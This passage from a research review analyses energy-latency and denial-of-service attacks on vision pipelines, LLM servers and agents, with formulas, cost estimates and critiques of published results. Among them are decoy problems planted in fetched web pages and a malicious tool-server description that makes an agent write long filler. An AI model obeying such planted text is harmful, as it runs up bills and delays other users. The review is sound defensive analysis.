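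Ma and colleagues tested four pipelines, each a detector with a tracker, on two sets of videos and three graphics processors. On average, the attack added 453.8 times the normal tracking time and 28.4 times the normal time for the whole pipeline. The tracking average is high largely because of one pipeline, FairMOT, on driving videos, where the increases ranged from 1,573 to 2,648 times. Over all 24 combinations, the median increase for tracking is about 236 times. The median for the whole pipeline is about 25 times, close to its average.

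### When a slow stage makes the whole system late

Tracking slowed down far more than the whole pipeline because it normally takes only a small part of the total time. Gu and colleagues express this in a simple formula. Let *T* be the normal total time, *f* the share of it that the attacked stage takes, and *A* the factor by which the attack slows that stage. The other stages still take (1 − *f*)*T*, and the attacked stage now takes *A* × *f* × *T*. Adding the two and dividing by *T* gives

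end-to-end factor = 1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

The system misses a deadline *D* if this factor multiplied by *T* is greater than *D*. Solving for *A* gives the condition

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

In other words, the time the attack adds has to exceed the slack, the time that normally remains before the deadline.

With SlowTrack's averages, *f* is (28.4 − 1)/(453.8 − 1), or about 6 percent. If a pipeline normally needs 50 milliseconds and has a deadline of 100, tracking takes about 3 milliseconds and the pipeline has 50 milliseconds of slack. The frame is therefore late once tracking takes more than 53 milliseconds, about 18 times as long as normal. An attack that slows the tracker tenfold wouldn't cause any missed deadlines in this example.

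The 6 percent is an average over very different systems. Across individual combinations, tracking's share runs from 1.6 percent for FairMOT on one graphics processor to 44 percent for BoT-SORT on the same processor. With the same normal time and deadline, tracking would have to slow down about 63-fold to miss the deadline in the FairMOT pipeline, but only a little over threefold in the BoT-SORT pipeline. SlowTrack far exceeded both thresholds.

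In a second case, reported in *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran SlowTrack's released code on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful computer for vehicles and robots. The attack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to about 1,678 and tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds, a factor of 43. The whole pipeline took about 4.5 times as long. These figures imply that the pipeline normally took about 39 milliseconds, with tracking about 8 percent of that. With a 50-millisecond deadline, slowing tracking by a factor of about 4.3 would be enough to make a frame late. Under attack, every frame was late, compared with none before.

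The attack had no limit on how much it could change the pixels, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that a person wouldn't notice. It also failed on one of seven videos, where the number of tracks rose by only a factor of 1.2. Tracking accuracy fell from about 57 to 1 on a standard score where 100 is perfect, so a car would have bad data as well as late data.

The formula applies when the stages run one after another, but many systems let the detector start on the next frame while the tracker is still processing the last one. If the detector takes 30 milliseconds and the tracker 3, the system can deliver a result every 30 milliseconds until the tracker has slowed tenfold. Each result arrives later, but the number per second stays the same. If the tracker slows further, it limits the rate, and the system has to queue or drop frames.

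The same formula works for batteries if *f* is a share of energy instead of time. Suppose an adaptive network accounts for 60 percent of a sensor's energy use, and an attacker makes the network do 1.67 times its usual work on every input, as in the ILFO example. If the network's energy use rises in proportion to its work, the sensor uses 1.4 times as much energy, and a battery meant to last a year is empty after about 261 days.

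### How practical are attacks on suppression?

Most of these results come from the people who designed the attacks. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues independently tested four attacks on non-maximum suppression, using an evaluation method they call EVADE. The attacks were Phantom Sponges, *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Overload and Daedalus, an older attack that aims to cause wrong detections but also floods the suppression step. The team used 7 hardware platforms and 15 YOLO detectors. In their abstract, they conclude that such attacks, in their current form, "are just fantasy".

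Gu and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the attacks transferred poorly. In their summary, an attack computed for one YOLO version or size didn't work on another. The fixed patterns from Phantom Sponges and its successor also failed on a different set of images, even from one set of driving scenes to another. An attacker would therefore need to know exactly which detector a car uses and what kind of scenes it sees. The attacks did still work when the same model was converted to a different file format, and Overload also worked when the model's numbers were rounded to 8 bits.

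The evidence on timing is less direct because Monteuuis and colleagues didn't time every attack on every platform. They measured how long suppression takes for different numbers of artificial boxes and compared the results with deadlines of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When suppression ran on a graphics processor, no detector could produce enough candidates to exceed those deadlines. On an ordinary processor, the result depended on the model. YOLOv5 passes up to 25,000 candidates to suppression, enough for that step to take 2 seconds. YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000, which kept the time under 500 milliseconds.

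This is hard to reconcile with the roughly 213 milliseconds in *Overload*, which would miss a 100-millisecond deadline. Different settings may explain the gap: the original attack experiments allowed up to 30,000 boxes to remain after suppression, while the usual limit is 300. Monteuuis and colleagues consider the higher limit unrealistic for most uses. It's difficult to say more without both sets of measurements from the same device and settings.

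The EVADE team also tried lowering the maximum number of boxes that leave suppression from 300 to 10. Under attack, the number of boxes fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 for ordinary images. The limit itself guarantees a count of at most 10, so the drop doesn't show that the defence made suppression any faster. The program compares all the candidates before it discards the surplus, so it still does the extra work the attacker created.

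Such a limit is an output cap, which restricts the results that leave a stage. An admission cap restricts the work that enters a stage, so it would have to come before the comparisons. The output cap helps the next stage, because the tracker receives at most 10 boxes per frame. But tracks can still build up over many frames, and SlowTrack worked with a cap of 500. A cap of 10 would also throw away real cars and pedestrians on a busy street.

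EVADE gives good reason to doubt that the published attacks on suppression would delay a real car by much, especially if the attacker doesn't know which detector the car uses. But "fantasy" is too strong a word for latency attacks on cameras in general, because the evaluation covers only one family of detectors and one step, and leaves out attacks on the tracker.

### Detectors without suppression

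Some newer detectors have no suppression step. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are trained to give each object a single box, and RT-DETR always produces 300 predictions. Their computation is the same for an empty street and a crowded one, so phantom boxes can't slow them down.

Attacks on these three detectors can still slow the tracker. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked them with white-box access and one fixed pattern per detector, using driving videos and a Jetson AGX Orin. The attack's objective favors confident boxes spread over the image, because boxes close together might become a single track. The detectors' own running time stayed within 1 percent of normal.

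When the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, a common limit for changes that are hard to see, the total time with the ByteTrack tracker rose by a factor of 1.47 for YOLOv10, 1.18 for YOLO26 and 1.09 for RT-DETR, and no frame missed the 33-millisecond deadline. At 32 levels, the YOLOv10 pipeline took 6.9 times as long and missed 62 percent of its deadlines. With OC-SORT, a tracker that does more work per box, it took 13.54 times as long and every frame was late.

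The paper describes severe failures as limited to the strongest setting, but in its detailed results, YOLO26 with OC-SORT already missed 69 percent of its deadlines at 16 levels. For some combinations, severe failures therefore seem to begin somewhere between 8 and 16 levels. The timing results don't show whether a person would notice the pattern at that strength.

TrackFlood also illustrates why a slowdown factor is not very informative without the deadline. YOLOv10 with OC-SORT slowed down by a factor of 2.11 at 8 levels but missed no deadlines, because it was fast before the attack. RT-DETR with ByteTrack slowed down less, by a factor of 1.90 at 32 levels, but missed 26 percent of its deadlines, because the detector already took up much of the 33 milliseconds available.

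Even a tracker with slack can run close to its deadline without an attack. BoT-SORT, which spends a large, fixed amount of time correcting for camera movement, missed 7 percent of its deadlines with YOLOv10 at an attack strength of 4 levels, where the attack had almost no effect. This fixed time also makes its slowdown factors look small.

### From a digital image to a road

In nearly all of this evidence, researchers changed the pixels in a file. An attacker outside the car has to change what the camera sees, from varying distances and in varying light. To change the pixels directly, an attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the detector, for example through a compromised camera driver.

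The often-cited crash rate for SlowTrack comes from a simulator. Ma and colleagues took delays measured in their digital experiments and added them to Apollo, Baidu's software for self-driving cars. They ran each pipeline ten times with another car changing lanes and ten times at a junction with a stop sign. The simulated car crashed in 95 percent of the runs with SlowTrack's delays, in about 30 percent with delays from the earlier attacks, and never without an attack. This is good evidence that delays of that size are dangerous for Apollo in those two situations, but not that an attacker could cause them on a road. The paper says it is still unclear whether the attack would work physically.

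Two teams have used projectors to display their patterns. *SlowPerception* (2024) filmed the scene with a camera that moved as a car would. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 tracks in memory. This was shorter than in the digital version, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 35 metres in that time. Muller, Song and colleagues developed the other attack, DetStorm, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*. According to Gu and colleagues, DetStorm increased the number of detected objects by 506 percent on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. EVADE didn't test it because the attack's code wasn't public. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but they haven't measured this.

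CP-FREEZER targets cars that exchange sensor data by radio and combine it. The attacker sends manipulated data as one of the participants, so the attack doesn't depend on a camera capturing a pattern. On a testbed with a real vehicle, it pushed processing time past 3 seconds per frame.

| Attack | How it reaches the system | Most realistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | Digital image | Tests on the model alone |
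| Overload | Digital image | Timing on a small onboard computer |
| TrackFlood | Digital image | Timing on an onboard computer |
| SlowTrack | Digital image | Timing on onboard and desktop hardware; crashes in a simulator |
| DetStorm | Projector | Timing on hardware like a car's |
| SlowPerception | Projector | Filmed projections; collisions in a simulator |
| CP-FREEZER | Radio messages between cars | Tests on a vehicle testbed |

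None of these experiments delayed a car in ordinary traffic. If an attack does make a frame late, the consequence depends on what the software does next. A car that slows down whenever its camera data is old would lose time, while one that keeps driving based on the last known positions of nearby objects could hit something.

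## Shared services: when one user's request delays another's

A hosted language model answers many customers from the same graphics processors, whereas a car's computer serves only that car. An attacker who sends the model a prompt that takes five minutes to answer waits five minutes, and that delay alone isn't denial of service. The sponge experiment on Azure did not determine whether such requests also delay other customers.

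Whether one user's request delays another's depends on which resources they share and how much spare capacity those resources have. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. They found that very long answers can leave other users almost unaffected, then built an attack that delays those users. Their detailed results suggest that long answers alone do more harm than the paper's abstract implies.

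### How batching isolates users

The first test used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. The server ran up to 16 requests at a time. Between 50 and 75 percent of the requests were LoopLLM attacks, which make a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Normal users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7 percent.

Wang and colleagues credit continuous batching, which admits a new request whenever a running one finishes. Suppose a server can run four requests at once, the attacker's answer takes 1,000 passes through the network, and each ordinary answer takes 100. The letters in the table stand for ordinary requests, in order of arrival.

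| Passes | Static batching | Continuous batching |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Attacker, A, B, C | Attacker, A, B, C |
| 101–200 | Attacker, three empty places | Attacker, D, E, F |
| 201–300 | Attacker, three empty places | Attacker, G, H, I |
| 301–1,000 | Attacker, three empty places | Attacker, three new requests every 100 passes |
| 1,001–1,100 | D, E, F, G | Four new requests |

With static batching, request D waits for the attacker's answer to finish even though three places in the batch are empty. At 0.02 seconds per pass, D waits 18 seconds longer than it would with continuous batching. In the first 1,000 passes, the static server answers 3 ordinary requests and the continuous server answers 30. Without the attacker, the continuous server would have answered 40, so the attacker uses a quarter of its capacity but doesn't block the queue.

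Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the delay. On average, one hostile request adds at most the time the server needs to read its prompt, divided by the number of places, no matter how long the answer is. If reading takes 100 milliseconds and there are 16 places, the limit is about 6 milliseconds.

This holds only if the server has enough memory and isn't too busy. The derivation assumes that utilisation, the share of capacity in use, stays below 1 − 1/*B*, where *B* is the number of places. For 16 places, that is about 94 percent. If attackers in the example above held all four places, D would wait 1,000 passes under either method. The small delays in the test therefore suggest that the server usually had a free place, even when three quarters of the requests were hostile.

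Users in the same batch also share the connection between the processor and its memory. The server reads the KV cache of every running request in every pass, so long hostile texts slightly slow the output for everyone in the batch. In the test, the time per output token rose by about 5 milliseconds, or 7 percent, which adds 2.5 seconds to a 500-token answer. The researchers consider this effect too weak to count as denial of service.

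### How much text fits in memory

Isolation fails when the KV cache fills up. The memory a model needs for each token is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache stores both keys and values. A KV head is one of several sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

The configuration file that Qwen, the developer of Qwen3-8B, published for the model lists 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes. The model files from Qwen total 16.4 GB, and Wang and colleagues let vLLM use 90 percent of the card. That gives roughly:

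- usable memory: 48 × 0.90 = 43.2 GB
- left after loading the model: 43.2 − 16.4 = 26.8 GB
- tokens that fit: 26.8 billion ÷ 147,456 ≈ 182,000

The cache holds somewhat fewer than 182,000 tokens in practice, because the server also needs working memory. A cache of 182,000 tokens would fit about 600 short conversations of 300 tokens each, but the configuration file allows up to 40,960 tokens per request. Five requests of that length would need about 30 GB, more than the 26.8 GB left after loading the model. With 16 places, the cache would fill only if the requests averaged more than about 11,000 tokens, which may be why memory caused no trouble in the first test.

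The memory needed per token varies a lot between models and does not depend only on their size. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* that a request of 10,000 tokens takes 4.8 gibibytes (GiB, about 1.07 GB each) on Llama-3.1-405B, but only 0.65 GiB on DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is larger, but it stores its keys and values in compressed form.

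### What happens when memory runs out

By default, vLLM admits requests in the order they arrive. If the first request in the queue doesn't fit into the free memory, the server admits no requests, even if smaller ones behind it would fit, a problem engineers call head-of-line blocking. Suppose there is room for 3,000 tokens. The first request contains a document of 5,000 tokens, and the ten requests behind it are questions of 200 tokens each. The ten questions would fit together, but they all have to wait until the server has freed enough memory for the document.

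The server can also interrupt requests that are already running. Each request needs more memory with every token the model generates for it. When memory runs out, the server has to remove a request from memory so the others can continue. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* guide, vLLM does this when cache space runs out, and recomputes the removed requests once there is enough space again.

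Suppose a user has sent a prompt of 3,000 tokens and received 1,000 tokens of the answer when the server evicts the request. The server discards about 590 MB of cached results and later has to process all 4,000 tokens again before it can write the next one. Meanwhile, the user sees the answer stop partway through. If the memory is nearly full, an attacker may need to add only a few tokens to cause this. Wang and colleagues note that optimised software makes recovery faster than their formulas predict.

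According to Wang and colleagues, vLLM normally evicts the request it admitted most recently. This protects long-running requests, including an attacker's request for a long answer, but delays users who have just arrived.

The Fill and Squeeze attack needs only black-box access. It fills the cache with long outputs and then keeps it nearly full, so the server repeatedly blocks the queue and evicts running requests. The table lists the average time to first token for normal users, in seconds. For comparison, it includes Engorgio, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack, which makes a model reason longer by giving it text in an unusual encoding.

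| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze with plain-text prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

The paper gives two summaries of these delays, and neither quite matches its table. According to the abstract, time to first token rose to 75 to 742 times its normal value. The introduction gives a slowdown of 20 to 280 times, apparently compared with earlier attacks. In the table, the two versions of Fill and Squeeze raised the average by factors of roughly 70 to 800 compared with no attack. Compared with the strongest earlier attack on each model, the better version was 20 times as effective on Qwen3-8B, 10 times on Gemma3-12B and only 1.2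 times on the DeepSeek model.

These results also weaken the paper's claim that attacks on output length are "largely ineffective" against modern servers. LoopLLM had hardly delayed anyone in the first test, but this time it made the average wait on the same model 12 times as long. It also caused 1,104 evictions, so the memory must have filled up. ExtendAttack made users of the DeepSeek model wait 13 seconds on average, longer than Fill and Squeeze did with plain-text prompts. On reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B, ExtendAttack alone made users wait 20 seconds on average, and adding Fill and Squeeze raised this to 28 seconds.

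The isolation result is probably correct for a server with spare memory, but it doesn't show that long outputs are harmless to other users in general. An attacker who knows nothing about the server's state can still fill its memory by accident.

How long an attack delays other users also depends on the serving software. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on SGLang, another open-source program. Engorgio had no effect on Gemma3-12B under vLLM, but under SGLang it caused an average wait of 201 seconds. LoopLLM caused an average wait of 267 seconds, longer than the 212 seconds caused by Fill and Squeeze. The researchers attribute this to SGLang reserving room for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request. The reservations can therefore use up the memory budget while much of the memory is still empty.

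### Who waits, and for how long

An average can hide how unevenly delays fall across requests. When LoopLLM attacked the DeepSeek model, the mean time to first token was 1.07 seconds, but 99 percent of requests waited 0.56 seconds or less. For the mean to be that high, the slowest 1 percent must have waited more than 50 seconds on average.

With plain-text prompts, Fill and Squeeze produced a mean wait of 11 seconds and a P99 of 400 seconds on Qwen3-8B. A small group of users again accounted for much of the average, so a typical user may have waited far less than 11 seconds. On Gemma3-12B, the mean was 98 seconds and the P99 was 168 seconds. These are close enough that most users probably had a long wait, which is much stronger evidence of denial of service.

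All the results in the table come from a single graphics card. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight cards, an attack of the same strength no longer worked, because the servers had far more room for the cache. Large providers have many more cards than that, but they also have more customers, whose ordinary traffic fills part of the cache. In a production service that the researchers observed but did not attack, cache use reached 63 percent at high load, so an attacker would have had to fill only the remaining 37 percent.

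The attack also relies on several default settings of vLLM, including a shared cache with no limit per customer and a queue that doesn't prioritize small requests. Fair scheduling and quotas would weaken the attack.

### Full memory without an attacker

Honest users can fill the memory too. Shi and colleagues replayed 399 olympiad-level mathematics problems on Qwen3-32B, using Nvidia H200 cards. The median output was 17,089 tokens, which takes about 4.5 GB of cache. In each of the three existing serving setups they tested, 21 to 23 percent of requests stalled for more than a minute. About one in six stalled for more than five minutes.

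The stalls came from repeated eviction. In a separate test with a deliberately smaller cache, one request stopped for 21.5 seconds, produced 28 tokens and then stopped for another 26.3 seconds. The median longest pause was 0.09 seconds for requests that the server never evicted, 22 seconds for those it evicted once and 40 seconds for those it evicted repeatedly. Shi and colleagues point out that the groups also differed in output length and in how full the memory was, so eviction may not explain the whole difference.

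Time to first token doesn't include these pauses, because they happen after the answer has started. A server can avoid evictions by admitting fewer requests, but this only moves the wait to the start. In the same replays, a simple limit on the number of running requests delayed the first token by several minutes.

A small server can run out of memory much sooner. *ThinkTrap* (2025) describes a test on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer hardware from 2018, running an 8-billion-parameter model. Ten hostile prompts arrived per minute, few enough to stay within an ordinary rate limit, and each took about four minutes to answer. At that rate, about 40 requests would be in progress at any time, but they slowed each other down, so more piled up. After about 80 prompts the memory ran out, and many requests failed or timed out.

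This is a clear case of denial of service, but the server was easy to overload because it ran on Transformers, a general-purpose software library, rather than a dedicated serving program such as vLLM. The test also measured the server's overall speed, so it doesn't show how long ordinary users would have waited.

### How queues magnify a small increase in work

When many users share a server, the delay doesn't rise in proportion to the work. The simplest model of this is a queue with one server, random arrivals and random service times. If *S* is the average time needed to serve one request and ρ is the utilisation, then

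average time in the system = *S* ÷ (1 − ρ)

At a utilisation of 0.40, the server is idle more than half the time and many requests don't wait at all, whereas at 0.864 a new request usually finds others ahead of it. The work has grown by a factor of 2.16, but the average time has grown by a factor of (1 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.864), or about 4.4. The next table applies the same increase in work to servers with different starting utilisations.

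| Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Increase in average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.216 | 1.15 times |
| 0.20 | 0.432 | 1.4 times |
| 0.40 | 0.864 | 4.4 times |
| 0.45 | 0.972 | about 20 times |

If the server's utilization is above 0.463 before the attack, the added work pushes the total load past capacity, and the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts. An attack that is harmless at night, when traffic is light, can therefore stop the service at noon.

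The factor of 2.16 comes from *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), which studied a system in which a small image classifier on a device answers when its confidence is high and otherwise sends the picture to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so that the small model's top two answers get nearly equal scores. With white-box access, this raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 percent, without any additional requests from the device. An attacker who could see only whether a picture went to the cloud reached 88.5 percent.

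To find out how this affects other users, they simulated a queue with service times measured on a data-centre graphics processor. Fifty clients, half of them hostile, each sent one picture per second. The cloud model could handle about 36.5 pictures per second. It received about 23 per second before the attack (a utilisation of 0.63) and about 36.5 during it (1.00). Demand rose only 1.6-fold because just half of the clients were sending altered pictures.

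For ordinary users whose pictures went to the cloud, the attack raised P99 latency by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8. The researchers tested four arrival patterns, such as random requests and requests in bursts, and the factor varied mainly because latency without the attack differed between patterns. With the attack, P99 was about 1.6 to 1.7 seconds for all four. Without it, P99 ranged from 0.13 to 0.76 seconds, because bursts cause queues on their own.

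The length of the queue probably explains the similar results under attack. The simulated system held at most 64 requests and took 27.4 milliseconds for each, so the last request in a full queue would wait about 1.75 seconds. A longer queue would have meant longer waits, and with a shorter one the cloud would have turned more requests away. When the cloud turned a picture away, the user got the small model's answer immediately, but that answer was less likely to be correct.

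More than half of the ordinary pictures never went to the cloud, so the attack didn't delay them. The simulation also left out network delays and processed one picture at a time. A language model with continuous batching would behave differently in detail, but it too has much less spare capacity when it is already busy.

### Shared guardrails and chains of models

Many AI services use several models for one request, and any of them can delay the others. A common example is a guardrail, a model that checks prompts or answers for forbidden content. If every request has to pass the same guardrail, an input that takes it a long time to process can delay users whose prompts are short and simple. In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made guardrails generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens and take up to 148 times as long. A single manipulated document could delay other AI agents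 that used the same guardrail.

A single large model can have a similar weak point if it is spread over several processors. Some models consist of many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called RepetitionCurse, in which repetitive prompts make the model send all tokens to the same experts. The processors that hold those experts fall behind while others sit idle. The attack roughly tripled latency on the model Mixtral-8x7B.

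In a chain of models, one model's output determines how much work the next one gets. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on such chains that controls which path the work takes. In one traffic-monitoring system, a detector sends images of people to a face-recognition model and images of cars to a model that reads licence plates. Each car needs about 32 times as much arithmetic as each person, so an attacker who can make the detector report nonexistent objects does the most damage by making it report cars.

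With white-box access, the attack increased the arithmetic in one system by a factor of 2,407 and the latency in another by a factor of 419. Most of the models in these systems had not been trained, so the figures illustrate how extra computation and delay multiply along a chain but are not predictions of what would happen in practice.

The team then built a more realistic traffic system from trained models and sent it 100 images. It processed 0.66 images per second when all of them were ordinary, but only 0.037 when 10 were hostile, which increased the total time from two and a half minutes to about 45. The ordinary images were delayed because they shared the system with thousands of detections of cars that weren't there.

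Li and colleagues also tried placing short buffers between the models that discard new work when full. When every image was hostile, the buffers raised the speed from 0.006 images per second to between 0.29 and 0.40, compared with 0.58 for ordinary images. But the system discarded up to 96.7 percent of the detections. They conclude that a real system would fail to record 96 percent of passing vehicles, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because nearly all the discarded detections were false. A full buffer discards new detections whether they are real or false, so it would probably lose many real cars too, but measuring how many would require a test with a mix of hostile and ordinary images.

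### Real outages

The best-known outages of AI services had more ordinary causes, as far as the companies have explained them. On November 8, 2023, ChatGPT was repeatedly unavailable, and OpenAI said the traffic looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, which is an ordinary flood of requests. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI had an outage of several hours because its own new monitoring system overloaded the software that manages its servers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks, but its notice didn't say what kind.

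Neither company described any of these as an energy-latency attack. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because an operator could easily mistake one for heavy use. When vLLM evicts a request, it can log a warning that cache space is short, but the warning doesn't show whether the cache was filled by an attacker or by people with difficult mathematics problems. Shi and colleagues found that mathematics problems alone caused stalls of several minutes.

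The evidence that an outsider can delay other customers' requests comes from servers and simulations that researchers ran themselves. Wang and colleagues did not attack any public services, and Li and colleagues used only models they hosted. Their results make denial of service plausible for a small or busy server with default settings. They are much weaker evidence about the largest providers, whose capacity and scheduling rules are mostly not public.

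## Cost: when the service stays up and the bill is the damage

An operator can avoid queues by renting more computers whenever demand rises. Users then get their answers on time even during an attack, but the operator gets a larger bill. Security researchers call this kind of attack "denial of wallet."

Kelly, Glavin and Barrett's *Denial of Wallet* (2021) defined the term for serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's program each time a request arrives and charges for the running time. The cloud company adds machines automatically, so a flood of requests that would overwhelm an ordinary server instead produces a huge number of billed runs. The paper also describes a slower attack using a "leech", a program that keeps sending requests at a rate low enough to look like a normal user.

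Denial-of-wallet attacks, which run up the victim's bill, were once considered unique to serverless computing. That no longer seems right, because language model providers charge by the token, which exposes their customers in much the same way. OWASP now counts denial of wallet as a form of unbounded consumption.

### Is it an availability attack?

Researchers disagree about whether denial of wallet is an attack on availability. *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) classifies it as one, on the grounds that any denial of service exhausts a resource and here the resource is the budget. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) describes the damage as financial, "without disrupting availability".

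The second view fits NIST's definition of denial of service better as long as the operator can pay the bill. If every request gets a prompt answer, no user has lost access or had to wait, and the operator has suffered something closer to fraud. A large enough loss can close a business, but that doesn't make the attack a denial of service, since embezzlement can also close a business and isn't classed as one.

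Many systems cut off the service when its budget runs out. Suppose an application normally spends $100 a day on tokens and an attack raises this to $1,000. If the owner has set a monthly limit of $6,000, the application stops after six days and stays off for the rest of a 30-day month. If there is no limit, it runs all month and the owner owes $30,000. Kelly and colleagues say that time-outs and limits on requests likewise turn denial of wallet back into denial of service.

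The same requests can run up a bill or shut users out, depending on the owner's settings. It therefore seems most sensible to call denial of wallet an availability attack once a budget, quota or credit limit shuts users out, and a financial loss until then. The label then depends on the victim's circumstances, as it does under NIST's definition, where what counts as time-critical depends on the service.

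### Who pays for the extra work

With a flat subscription, the user pays the same however long the answers are, so the provider bears the cost of the extra computing. Usage limits cap that cost. Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026), a third-party guide, describes plans that let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on one of Anthropic's most expensive models, and cheaper plans on which subscribers need prepaid credits, charged at the per-token price, to use it.

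The same limits can hurt the subscriber. OpenAI promises in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that shorter outputs let people get more done within their usage limits. If text planted by an attacker lengthens outputs so that every request uses seven times as much of the allowance, a week's allowance lasts one day. The subscriber receives no extra bill but can't use the model for the next six days, which is a loss of availability.

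With pay-per-token access, whoever sends the request pays for it. An attacker who sends expensive prompts from their own account therefore brings the provider revenue, and does harm only if the requests also delay other people.

Many applications pay for their users' requests. A shop may offer a free chatbot and pay a model company for every token the chatbot reads or writes. The shop's bill then depends on what strangers type and on which web pages the chatbot fetches, so this arrangement is the most exposed of the four.

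On a battery-powered device, an energy attack causes little financial loss but can stop the service by draining the battery. A full phone battery holds less than a cent's worth of electricity, but the phone is useless once the battery is empty. Gu and colleagues give the example of a sensor whose model suddenly draws ten times its planned energy, so the battery runs out before the sensor has finished its job.

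### An example with current prices

Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) gives the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question of 100 tokens after fetching a web page. Model companies bill fetched text as input, and Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives about 2,500 tokens as the length of an average web page. For the output, take the numbers Liu and colleagues measured on GPT-5: 1,232 tokens for a short factual question, and 11,301 in their test of OverThink, the attack that plants a decoy problem in a page. Assume that the decoy adds 500 tokens to the page and that the provider bills reasoning tokens as output. The cost per request is then:

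- ordinary page: 2,600 × $8/million + 1,232 × $40/million ≈ $0.07
- page with a decoy: 3,100 × $8/million + 11,301 × $40/million ≈ $0.48

The next table shows who pays for 10,000 requests with the decoy.

| How the attacker reaches the model | Attacker's token bill | Extra cost to the application's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the requests from a paid account | $4,768 | None |
| Sends them through a free chatbot | None | $4,768 |
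| Plants the decoy in a page that the chatbot fetches for real users | None | $4,068 |

The last figure is lower because those users would have asked their questions anyway, and the owner would have paid $701 for the answers.

The attacker with a paid account pays the provider $4,768. The provider could still lose money if its computing costs exceeded its prices, but an attacker has no particular reason to expect that. The other two attackers pay only for hosting a page or running a simple program. A leech that sent the free chatbot one such request per minute would add about $20,600 to the chatbot owner's monthly bill, and few rate limits would catch it.

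These amounts are rough because GPT-5 is more than a year old, and a newer model may use more or fewer tokens on a decoy. Using GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, at $2 and $10 per million tokens would divide every amount in the table by four.

Planting text has drawbacks for the attacker too. Attackers can't control how many chatbots fetch the page, and they will find it hard to target one company unless its chatbot is known to read particular sites. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, also seem to react very little to decoys.

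### Agents that pay for every step

An agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps and calls tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. Each step is a separate request to the model, with its own output and cost. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked agents by increasing both the number of steps and the amount of text in each.

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The server that runs a tool sends the agent a description of what the tool does and how to call it. In this attack, the attacker controls such a server and changes only the description. The new description presents the tool as a procedure with several stages, each requiring the agent to write a long piece of filler. The server acknowledges each stage and returns the real result only after the last one. The user eventually gets a correct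 answer, and so has little reason to suspect the tool.

Zhou and colleagues tested six open models on two collections of tasks. The paper's factor of 658 comes from the most extreme case, in which Mistral Large normally wrote 87 tokens per task and wrote 57,255 under attack. Yet that was the lowest token count under attack in any of the twelve combinations of model and task collection. The smallest factor was 65.5, in a combination where Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, because the model normally wrote 1,298.

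The abstract reports a 658-fold increase in cost per query, but that figure is a ratio of output tokens, and the bill would grow by less. Suppose the user's request and the tool's description take 1,000 tokens, and the agent resends the whole conversation at every step, as agents usually do. An ordinary task takes two steps, one to call the tool and one to answer, and costs about 2 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, mostly for input. Under attack, with the 57,255 tokens spread evenly over six tool calls, the task costs about $3.95, roughly 200 times as much. Prompt caching, which discounts text the model has already processed, would reduce that ratio further.

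A limit on each answer doesn't prevent this. The experiments allowed at most 16,384 tokens per answer, but an agent may produce many answers during one task:

total output ≤ number of answers × limit per answer

Six answers can therefore reach 98,304 tokens, and the highest average in the paper was 90,298. Without a limit on the number of steps, the total has no limit. Input adds up even faster, because the agent rereads its earlier calls at every later step. If each of *n* tool calls contains *L* tokens, the agent rereads *L* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. That is 21*L* for six calls and 78*L* for twelve, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the rereading.

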